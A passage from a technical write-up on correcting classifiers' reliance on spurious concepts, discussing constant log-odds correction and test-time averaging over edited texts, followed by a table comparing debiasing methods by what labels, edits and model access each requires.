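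When the concept shifts the log-odds by a constant, one could also estimate that constant and subtract it, without editing the text. Matton and colleagues tried something similar, using the models' predictions for ten invented biographies per gender that didn't mention work. For models trained on text and label, this gave an AUROC of 0.933 on reversed biographies, as good as averaging, although the probabilities were less accurate. The corresponding correction for mathematics gave an AUROC of only 0.111.

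Averaging requires a good editor. If the editor adds a complaint whenever it adds a mention of food, the average will include the effect of that complaint. A rule that replaces one sentence in a mathematics prompt is far easier to get right than an edit that removes mentions of food from a review.

### What each method requires

The table assumes that the developer has labelled data for any training. The last column shows what access to the model is necessary.

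| Method | Concept named in advance? | Extra labels | Edited texts | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal or conditional penalty | Yes | Concept, for each training text | None | Weights |
| Retraining on guessed groups | No | None | None | Weights |
| Edits that reverse the label | No | None | For training | Training access |
| Edits that change the concept | Yes | None, if every text is edited | For training | Training access |
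| Invariant risk minimisation | No, but the shortcut must vary between sources | Source of each training text | None | Weights |
| CURE | No | Concept, which GPT-4o can supply | None | Weights |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | None | None, only an added instruction | Training access |
| Test-time averaging, equal weights | Yes, with all its values | None, not even for the task | For every new text | Predicted probabilities |
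| Test-time averaging, estimated weights | Yes, with all its values | None, not even for the task | For every new text | Predicted probabilities and text probabilities |
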